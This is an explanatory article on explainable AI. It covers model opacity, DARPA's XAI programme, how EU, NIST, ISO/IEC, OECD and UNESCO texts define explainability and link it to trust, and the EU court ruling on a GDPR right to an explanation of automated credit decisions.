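# Definitions of explainable AI and the claim that explanations make systems trustworthy

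## Opaque models, explanations and the claim about trust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the workings and outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Courts, hospitals and lenders use systems whose outputs their own staff often cannot explain, and policy documents, technical standards and laws now call for such systems to be explainable. Many of these texts also state that explanation builds trust, or that a system must be explainable to be trustworthy. However, understanding a system is different from being willing to depend on it, and the link between the two needs to be supported by argument and evidence.

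### Models, features and a refused loan

A model, in machine learning, is a function that turns a description of a case into an output such as a score, a label or a sentence. The items in the description are the model's inputs, or features. Suppose a bank scores loan applications on two features, yearly income and the number of payments the applicant has missed on earlier debts:

Score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 15 × missed payments

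The bank approves every application that scores 30 or more. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment scores 20 + 20 − 15 = 25, so the bank refuses the loan. Anyone who can do the sum can see why, because every applicant gets half a point for each thousand euros of income and loses 15 points for each missed payment.

A banker could write such a formula by hand, or a computer could find the numbers in it by training on records of old loans that show whether the borrowers repaid them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a family of possible functions and initial values for the numbers. A loss function measures how far the outputs deviate from the true answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the deviation. The researchers then test the result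 on cases that they kept out of the training, and if it does well, they usually put it to use.

Most current AI uses a family of functions called neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the result on to the next layer. The first layer takes in the features, and the last produces the output. The layers in between are called "hidden". *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) explains that a network with more than one hidden layer is often called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

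Suppose a second bank uses a neural network instead of the formula. The network takes in income, missed payments and 298 other features from the applicant's account history, and it has two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. That makes 300 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 weights, or about 1.3 million. The same applicant applies, the network's output falls below the bank's threshold, and the bank refuses the loan.

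The second bank can print every weight in its network. A clerk with a calculator could repeat the whole computation and arrive at the same refusal, but would still not know what had counted against the applicant. No single weight shows the effect of a missed payment. That effect spreads through a thousand neurons in the first hidden layer and a million connections after it, and its size depends on the values of the other 299 features. An analyst could plot the network's decisions on a chart if it had only two features, but nobody can draw that chart for 300.

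Commercial systems are far larger than this. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released all the weights of its language model Kimi K3 for anyone to download, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. Someone reading one parameter per second would need about 89,000 years to read them all, and would find no rule among them.

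Even a network's designers, who have full access to its training, may not understand how it learns. Stein and Raidl call this lack of understanding of how the weights developed learning opacity. They distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that a finished network encodes. Learning opacity arises partly because small differences in the starting weights can grow during training, so two runs on the same loan files may produce quite different networks. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because the properties that cause it are also fundamental to how networks learn.

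### Complexity, secrecy and the reader's expertise

An opaque model is usually called a black box. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes a 1963 definition by the philosopher Mario Bunge, who used the term for a system that receives stimuli and produces reactions. In AI, it means a model that people cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complex or because somebody keeps its workings secret.

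In 2016, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to scale and complexity, to corporate or state secrecy, and to technical illiteracy. Philosophers still use her analysis, for instance in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). The second bank's network is opaque because of its complexity, and publishing it would not help. The first bank's formula is very simple, but if the bank keeps it secret, the applicant learns only that the application was refused. Even if the bank prints the formula in the letter, an applicant who has never worked with formulas may not understand it.

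COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is a well-known real example of a secret model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that its documentation indicates people could read the model if the company revealed it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If the people who enter them get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of catching it. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to add that themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this.

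Complexity and secrecy obstruct outsiders in different ways. As Rudin notes, researchers studying a complex public model at least know which variables it uses and what form it has, and they can study its parts. If a simple model is secret, they may not even be able to submit test cases. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because a very simple secret model is easy to reconstruct. Anyone who guessed that the first bank uses a weighted sum could recover all three of its numbers from the scores of three well-chosen trial applications. A company whose business is selling scores therefore has a reason to make its model more complicated than the task requires.

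Whether a model is opaque can depend on the reader's expertise. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) defines a black box as something whose inner mechanisms are unknown to the investigator or observer. By that definition, the same model can be a black box to a customer but not to the analyst who built it. The remedy depends on the cause of the opacity. Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or plain language helps readers who lack expertise. Neither helps much with a network that has millions of weights, which is the case most research on explainable AI addresses.

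### How the field got its name

Explanation was easier for early AI systems such as Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s that reached its diagnoses by applying rules people had written. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) recall that the developers of such programs soon found doctors unwilling to accept a diagnosis on faith, so the developers added a feature that showed how the program had reached it.

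A paper by van Lent and colleagues contains an early use of the name "Explainable AI (XAI)", for part of a training game called Full Spectrum Command. The player acts as a US Army captain and commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The software breaks an order to clear a building into tasks for squads, then for teams of four. The soldiers also react on their own to enemy fire, so a player cannot always tell which events followed from the order. In the review after each mission, the player can click on any soldier and choose questions from a menu about what the platoon was doing. Van Lent and colleagues worried that without explanations, players of games like this would blame the AI for failures that their own orders had caused. The information needed to answer the questions already existed, because programmers had written down each task with its conditions and goals.

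In August 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a new programme. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), started from the problem that learned models are opaque, which the agency described as partly a result of AI's success. Older systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning produced more effective systems, but without the readable trace.

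The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams worked on explainable models and ways of presenting explanations to users, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the agency chose "explainable" over words such as "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand with the help of effective explanations, and because it was interested in how people explain things to one another. The systems were meant for people to use in their work. One group of test problems concerned intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of a system's recommendations to pass on. The other concerned operators of autonomous vehicles and similar machines, who have to decide which tasks to delegate to them.

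DARPA's stated aim was that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" is important because an explanation that led an analyst to depend on a faulty system would raise trust but fail to meet this aim. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides on the programme's progress, lists a puzzled user's questions, including "When can I trust you?" The programme hoped that the same user would eventually be able to say "I know when to trust you."

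Gunning and Aha describe an evaluation plan in which users would work with a system that explained every output, the same system with partial explanations or none, and a conventional system for comparison. Evaluators would then measure the users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their task performance and whether their trust was appropriate. Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would have been more convenient, but they hold that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works.

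DARPA also assumed that more explainable models are usually less accurate, and it illustrated this with a chart on which deep learning ranks highest for performance and lowest for explainability. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Gunning and Aha themselves call their version "notional". Rudin cites her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid as a counterexample. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpretable models helped the team find mistakes in the data and improve its predictions significantly. This was only one project, in which the team built up meaningful variables step by step from messy records such as free-text trouble tickets, and Rudin grants that deep learning has a large lead for images. Still, the project shows that whether explainability reduces accuracy is an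 empirical question, and the answer can differ between tasks.

### Trust, trustworthiness and three claims

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. A system is trustworthy for a stated task if it deserves that trust. Either can exist without the other. For example, customers may trust a careless bank's scoring model and distrust a careful bank's model.

A lack of trust is often conflated with opacity, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, and many people believe that opening the black box will solve both problems. Opacity can make a system unpredictable for its users and lower their trust in it, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes, and it may also weaken their control over it. But users may be right to distrust a system, and an explanation that restored their trust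 would then do harm.

The claim that explanations create trust can therefore mean several things. It can mean that explanations make people trust a system more, which Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, call a "commonly held assumption". It can mean that a system nobody can explain cannot be trustworthy. Some philosophers would deny this. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses one view on which people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding how it works inside. The claim can also mean that explanations help people trust only the systems that deserve it, as DARPA hoped they would.

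## How official documents define explainability

In April 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines define explainability and claim both that explanations raise trust and that trustworthy systems must be understandable. Standards bodies and international organisations have also written definitions, which differ from the EU's and from one another.

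### The European Union's ethics guidelines

The European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work. The group published draft guidelines that December and, after a public consultation, delivered a revised version in March 2019 (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168*, 2019). The guidelines, which are not legally binding, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They set out four ethical principles, including explicability, and seven practical requirements, including transparency.

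The group writes that explicability is "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust" in AI systems. It says that processes should be transparent, that organisations should be open about what their systems can do and what they are for, and that people affected by a decision should be able to get an explanation of it, as far as possible. The claim about trust is a prediction about users' attitudes, which researchers could test by giving explanations to only some users, but the group cites no such experiment. The group also argues that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information. That reason would hold even if explanations had no effect on trust. For example, a loan applicant may need to know why a bank refused the loan in order to dispute the refusal, and may still distrust the bank afterwards.

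The definition comes under the transparency requirement and covers both the technical processes of a system and the human decisions around it, such as where to use it. Technical explainability requires that the system's decisions "can be understood and traced by human beings". The definition does not mention trust. People could still distrust a system that meets it, perhaps because they understand its decisions and think they are bad.

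In a later passage on explanation methods, the group says that for a system to be trustworthy, "we must be able to understand why it behaved a certain way". It calls this an open challenge for neural networks because the numbers inside a trained network are difficult to relate to its results. It adds that small changes in the data can drastically alter the output, and mentions a system that mistook a school bus for an ostrich.

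Read strictly, the passage implies that few if any systems built on neural networks were trustworthy in 2019. The group probably did not mean this, since its explicability principle has special provisions for black boxes. The condition may describe an ideal, or "understand" may mean something weaker than following the model from input to output, such as knowing from tests what kinds of error it makes. The wording allows either reading, and the two have very different consequences for a bank that wants to use a neural network.

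### Whose understanding, and of what

On a literal reading, "human beings" would have understood and traced the decision if a single engineer at the second bank could follow its network. The group expects more elsewhere in the guidelines. The explicability principle concerns the people a decision affects, and the transparency requirement calls for explanations suited to the recipient's expertise, such as that of a layperson, regulator or researcher. In a checklist at the end, the group asks developers whether they have ensured an explanation that all users can understand. But the user of a system is often not the person it affects. At the bank, the user is a loan officer, and the applicant may never see the software.

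The guidelines also name several things to explain. One is the individual decision, which matters to the refused applicant. Another is the system's general decision-making process, which would interest a regulator checking thousands of refusals. The guidelines also include the design choices, the degree to which the system shapes the organisation's own decisions, and the reasons for using it. A bank could explain why it had introduced a neural network, for example because it reduced losses from bad loans, without being able to explain a single refusal.

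It is less clear how well the recipient should understand the explanation. When a system significantly affects people's lives, they should be able to demand a timely and "suitable" explanation. If the first bank tells the applicant that income and missed payments determine the score, the applicant knows which factors matter. But without the formula, the applicant cannot work out that an income of €50,000 would have raised the score to the 30 points needed. A letter listing the factors and a letter giving the formula might both count as suitable, but they give the applicant different abilities, which research on human understanding treats separately.

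The group proposes that organisations assess themselves. Its revised checklist, published in July 2020, asks organisations whether they continuously survey users about whether they understand the system's decisions. Such a survey would reveal explanations that confuse people, but not explanations that people wrongly believe they have understood or that are clear but false.

### The exceptions for black boxes

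However, the group requires decisions to be explainable only "to the extent possible" and accepts that developers cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these black boxes, it suggests other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Traceability means documenting the data, algorithms and decisions, and auditability means enabling assessors to examine the algorithms, data and design process.

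The second bank could do all of this without explaining the refusal. It could store the applicant's 300 features, the output and the exact version of the network. It could let an auditor check how many approved borrowers had failed to repay, and whether the network refused some groups more often than others. The auditor might reasonably conclude that the network was reliable, but the applicant would still not know what had counted against the application. Such audits provide evidence about the quality of the whole system, which is highly relevant to its trustworthiness, but they do little to help an applicant who wants to contest one decision.

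The need for explicability also depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. The group contrasts poor shopping recommendations with systems that evaluate whether to release a convicted person on parole. However, it does not tell organisations to stop using a black box when the stakes are high and they cannot explain it. Its closest guidance is a checklist question about whether developers tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible.

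The group adds that developers might have to trade explainability against accuracy. DARPA made the same assumption in its chart, and Rudin disputes it. A developer who takes the trade-off for granted can use it to excuse choosing an opaque model. With all these qualifications, it is hard to name a system that would clearly violate the principle of explicability. A bank that neither documented its network nor let anyone audit it would do so, however, and a bank that kept a simple formula secret might.

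### Where explicability came from, and what critics said

The principle goes back to *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2018), by Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues. Floridi was also a member of the expert group. He and his colleagues compared six existing sets of AI principles and found that most of their content fitted four principles long familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

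In this framework, explicability mainly serves the other principles. People have to understand what a system does before they can judge whether it does good or harm, or decide sensibly whether to hand a decision over to it. If it treats someone unjustly, they have to know why and who must answer for it. None of this depends on whether explanations make anyone more trusting. An organisation can also provide accountability without intelligibility. The second bank, for example, could name a director who answers for every refusal and compensates applicants for errors, without making its network any more intelligible. The final EU guidelines make accountability a separate requirement, so explicability there is mostly about intelligibility and openness.

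The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence stayed closer to Floridi and colleagues in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) than in the final text. The draft adopted all five of their principles, and under explicability it called for systems to be both auditable and comprehensible to people with different levels of expertise. The final text includes the phrase "to the extent possible" and the special provision for black boxes. An audit can now substitute for comprehensibility, whereas the draft required both.

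AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, and members of a Swiss research task force objected to the draft's central concept during the consultation. Their response was titled *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, made a related objection in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the final guidelines came out. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, so it makes no sense to apply the word to machines.

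The glossary in the final guidelines gives a partial answer. It notes that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and it extends the idea to everyone involved in a system's life cycle and to the processes they follow. This broader definition is useful because the bank's customers depend on both the network and the people who chose and tested it. But it also makes it harder to assess the claim that explanations make systems trustworthy, because customers may learn very little about whether the bank's managers are honest from an account of how the network reached its output.

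The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticized the principle of explicability. It argued that the draft treated AI as inherently untrustworthy and that no evidence supported the claim that public trust requires explicability. The final text is less demanding of developers of black boxes, which partly addresses the concern about burdens on AI. But it still makes the claim about trust without evidence, so the Center's criticism on that point was fair. That criticism does not affect the argument that people need explanations to contest decisions, and the group could have based the principle on that argument alone.

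### Standards and international recommendations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has published two accounts of explainability. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes the properties that an AI system's explanations should have. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In July 2026, NIST was still revising the framework.

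The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee. Their standard 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) sets out the basic vocabulary. It was still in its first edition in June 2026, with two amendments in development. *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article by the French telecoms company Orange, reports that the standard defines an explainable system as one that can express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, notes that such an explanation shows why a system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one.

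The same committee produced a second definition in September 2025, in the technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC TS 6254). It defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The 2022 definition requires the system to express something, while the 2025 one also allows people to work out the reasons by looking at the model. The first bank's formula would therefore qualify without a separate explanation, at least for an audience that can read formulas.

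The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Both texts are addressed to governments and the organisations that develop and use AI.

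| Document | What the explanation covers | To whom | By what test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2019) | Decisions, technical processes and the organisation's reasons for using the system | Affected people, at a level that suits their expertise | Self-assessment with a checklist |
| Phillips and colleagues, Four Principles | An output or the process behind it | The intended recipients | Recipients understand it, and it correctly reflects the system's process; measures of both are still in development |
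| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | The mechanisms underlying the system's operation | Operators, overseers and users | No fixed test; descriptions should suit the recipient's role, knowledge and skill |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors that influence the results | Humans in general | Humans can understand the factors; the definition sets no measure |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Reasons for the system's behaviour | A given human audience | That audience can comprehend the reasons; the definition sets no pass mark |
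| OECD AI Principles (2024) | Data sources, factors, processes or logic behind an output | People the system affects | Information is plain and easy to understand, where feasible and useful |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Outcomes, and how each algorithmic building block contributes to them | End users in particular, when effects are lasting or serious | Outcomes should aim to be understandable and traceable; no measure |

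Official documents define explainability and interpretability differently. In the NIST framework, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made it and what the output means for the user. According to ITI, the ISO/IEC vocabulary puts the "why" under explainability. If a bank used a neural network to screen applicants and could truthfully list the main factors behind each refusal, the network would be explainable under ISO/IEC 22989. In NIST's terms, the list would help with interpretability but would not show how the network reached its decisions. ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and therefore use "explainability" as an umbrella term.

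The term "black box" has the same problem. A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 splits it into two terms. A closed box lets people obtain only its outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning that the model does not hold its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. COMPAS is a closed box, though apparently not an opaque one. Kimi K3 is opaque but not closed, because its weights are public but unreadable. A note in the draft covers this case, stating that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

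UNESCO extends explainability to the functioning of each algorithmic building block, and how demanding this is depends on what counts as a block. If every neuron counts as one, the second bank would have to explain what each of the 2,000 neurons in its hidden layers contributes to a refusal, which it cannot do. If the whole network counts as one block, the requirement adds almost nothing to an explanation of the outcome.

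The OECD's 2024 revision added a qualification. One stated aim of the 2019 text was to enable affected people to understand an outcome. The 2024 text calls for plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". A separate clause, without that qualification, calls for information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them. A bank might therefore argue that it cannot feasibly describe its network's logic, but it would still owe an applicant it refused enough information to dispute the decision. That information would probably have to include some account of the reasons.

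### What explanations are supposed to do for trust

NIST calls explainable AI "a key element of trustworthy AI", but its risk framework is less strict about explainability than the EU's passage on explanation methods. The framework describes validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for its other characteristics, which include safety, security, privacy, fairness, and explainability and interpretability. NIST regards an accurate but opaque system as undesirable. However, it accepts that the characteristics can conflict, that not all of them apply in every setting, and that organisations have to balance them.

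In the framework, NIST is also unusually open about its "underlying assumption", which is that people perceive negative risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. This may often be true. An applicant who doesn't know why they were refused could easily suspect discrimination, and a good explanation might remove the suspicion. But if the network does discriminate, the explanation changes the applicant's perception of the risk without changing the risk itself.

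Phillips and colleagues begin with the story of one author's father, who had cancer. His oncologist went through the treatment options with him and answered his questions, and he came to trust the treatment because he could understand the explanation. This is a plausible account of how trust arises, but whether the treatment deserved his trust depended on how well it worked.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes the overarching goal of explainability as evaluating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Explanations are meant to help users decide how much to rely on a system, for instance by uncovering unwanted bias. An explanation that reveals bias therefore succeeds even though it lowers trust. This goal is close to DARPA's aim of appropriate trust. The March 2025 draft defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". Its annex on limitations has a section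 on excessive persuasion, so ISO/IEC were evidently aware that an explanation can convince people more than it should.

### Clear explanations and accurate ones

Most of these definitions require that people understand the explanation. Phillips and colleagues also require it to be accurate, and they list four separate properties. An explainable system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Its explanations are meaningful, which means that the intended recipients understand them, and accurate, which means that they correctly reflect how the system arrived at its output. The system also keeps within its knowledge limits, operating only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it is confident enough. Phillips and colleagues do not think every AI system needs to provide explanations, and their principles apply to those that are supposed to.

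Supplying an explanation is a minimal requirement in this scheme, because an explanation can be wrong, uninformative or impossible to understand and still count. If the second bank sent the applicant a printout of its network's 1.3 million weights and the steps of the calculation, the printout would be accurate but useless to the applicant. If the bank sent a letter attributing its decision to the missed payment, the applicant would understand it, but it might be false. A survey of applicants would show that the printout didn't help them, but not whether the letter was accurate. To check that, someone has to compare the letter with what the network did.

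The accuracy of an explanation is also different from the accuracy of a decision. The network may be right that this applicant would fail to repay, while the letter gives a reason that had nothing to do with the output. If the network is wrong but the letter correctly reports its reason, the explanation is valuable because it shows the applicant what to dispute. Researchers have standard ways to measure how often a system decides correctly, but they were still developing measures of explanation accuracy when Phillips and colleagues wrote.

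The two properties can conflict. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who explains a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student and more simply still to friends. A short letter to a loan applicant has to leave out most of how 300 features affected the decision, so Phillips and colleagues allow some flexibility in how evaluators measure accuracy. This is sensible, but the principle sets no boundary between omissions that may be harmless, such as 290 minor factors, and those that would mislead the applicant, such as the one factor that decided the case.

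The requirement about knowledge limits covers inputs that a system was not designed to handle. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classification program that receives a picture of an apple. It should report that it found no bird instead of naming the nearest species. The second bank's network should likewise decline to score an applicant who has no account history. Phillips and colleagues expect this to increase trust because it prevents misleading, dangerous or unjust outputs. The added trust would come from better system behavior, which is a sounder basis for trust than a persuasive letter.

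### One refusal, two verdicts

Suppose the second bank has an old lending manual that requires staff to refuse anyone who earns less than €45,000 and has missed a payment. The applicant earns €40,000 and has missed one, so the bank's software adds a sentence to the refusal letter: "We could not approve your application because of your income and a missed payment." The software took this sentence from the manual without using the network. An analyst later reruns the applicant's file through the network with a higher income and no missed payment, and the output stays below the threshold. When the analyst instead lowers the number of cash withdrawals in the account history, the output rises above the threshold.

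ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it played any part in the process. The draft counts both as reasons for the system's behaviour, and an explanation can express either one, as long as humans can understand it. The letter contains an explanation by these definitions, because the manual's rule is sufficient for a refusal and the applicant can easily understand it.

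The letter is a meaningful explanation under the principles of Phillips and colleagues, but it fails on accuracy because income and the missed payment were not why the network's output fell below the threshold. A system that routinely sent such letters would not meet Phillips and colleagues' standard for explainable AI, even if readers were satisfied with the letters.

The ISO/IEC draft does include a concept, behavioural accuracy, that could cast doubt on the letter. Behavioural accuracy is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions, so an evaluator could apply the manual's rule to past applications and count how often it disagrees with the network. But if the two agreed on 950 of 1,000 applications, the letter would do well on this measure and still give this applicant the wrong reason. The draft also lists "ensuring that a decision was taken for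 the right reasons" among the objectives of explainability, and a justification that played no part in the decision cannot serve that objective. The applicant may spend a year getting a better-paid job and clearing the missed payment from the record, and the network may then refuse the loan again because of the cash withdrawals.

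## The legal right to an explanation in the European Union

The second bank's letter gives the applicant's income and a missed payment as the reasons for its decision, although neither explains the network's output. In the European Union, such a letter could break the law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, gives people rights against decisions that software makes about them. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that these rights include an explanation of what the software actually did. The AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation, but the EU has postponed the rules that this right depends on, so its effect is still uncertain.

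### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

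Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what a "controller" does with their data. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask whether the controller makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information without being asked.

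The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create obligations by themselves. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have.

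Lawyers and computer scientists argued for years about whether this amounted to a right. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed. They pointed out that the legislators had put the explanation in a recital and left it out of Article 22. They also argued that the information required by Articles 13 and 14 can only describe how a system works in general, because those articles apply before any decision exists, and they read the same words in Article 15 the same way. On their reading, the second bank could send every applicant an identical paragraph about its use of neural networks. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, which an identical paragraph would rarely do.

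### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough.

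CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had sent her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, so either the refusal made no sense or the company had explained the wrong score.

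In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify withholding the information. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. The city considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since the decision. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court had to determine exactly what information the company had to give her.

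That court appointed an expert, who said Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also called for a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. By this standard, the first bank would have to give its applicant the formula, the points for income and missed payments, and the scores of other applicants.

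The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice suspended the case while it decided another, SCHUFA, about a German credit agency. Both cases were difficult because the agency only produced a score and another company made the decision. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Court held in SCHUFA that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a lender could have referred questions about the score to the agency, which could have replied that it had not decided anything.

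### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK had won her final decision. It first considered the word "meaningful", whose translation varies between language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses a word for "relevant", and the German and English terms can suggest that the information is easy to understand as well as valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then found that the main purpose of the information was to let people express their view on an automated decision and contest it, which they could not do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

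The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result, so a general description of the system is not enough. The Court did not need to treat recital 71 as binding because it used the recital to interpret the article.

The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The second bank's letter, which the ISO/IEC draft would have accepted as a justification, does not meet this requirement because the network never applied the manual's rule. The same requirement applies to the reassuring score that CK received. If the Austrian court finds that a different profile led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it arrived at that profile.

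The Court also held that a company cannot comply merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of the second bank's 1.3 million weights would therefore not comply. The first bank's formula is so short that it might be enough with a sentence or two of explanation in plain language.

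A company must explain its automated decisions even when its model is complex. The EU ethics guidelines recommend explanations only "to the extent possible" and allow other measures for black boxes, but a bank cannot answer a request under Article 15(1)(h) with an audit report. If the bank cannot find out what its network did, it cannot answer the request lawfully. In practice, it would have to find a reliable method of explanation, use a simpler model, or leave the decision to people who do not rely heavily on the score.

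However, the Court suggested a fairly modest way to comply, saying the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The first bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €50,000 or had not missed a payment. The second could write that fewer cash withdrawals would have changed the outcome. Neither letter would reveal the model, and an applicant could act on either. With 300 features, though, many changes might reverse a refusal, and the Court gave no rule for choosing which to report.

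In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court said more simply that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. It remains unclear how they can know that the explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked about this directly, fearing that the right would be useless if a company could give false information without anyone noticing. The score that CK had received made this a reasonable worry. The Court of Justice required companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, and it confirmed that people can check whether their personal data are correct. But it did not require companies to give people the means of checking the explanation itself, such as the expert's list of other people's scores.

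### Trade secrets

Austrian law made this harder, because it generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Trade secrets and other people's personal data deserve protection, but a country cannot decide in advance that they always outweigh the right to an explanation.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. It could, for example, examine Dun & Bradstreet's formula and the scores of other customers in confidence and give CK only a short account.

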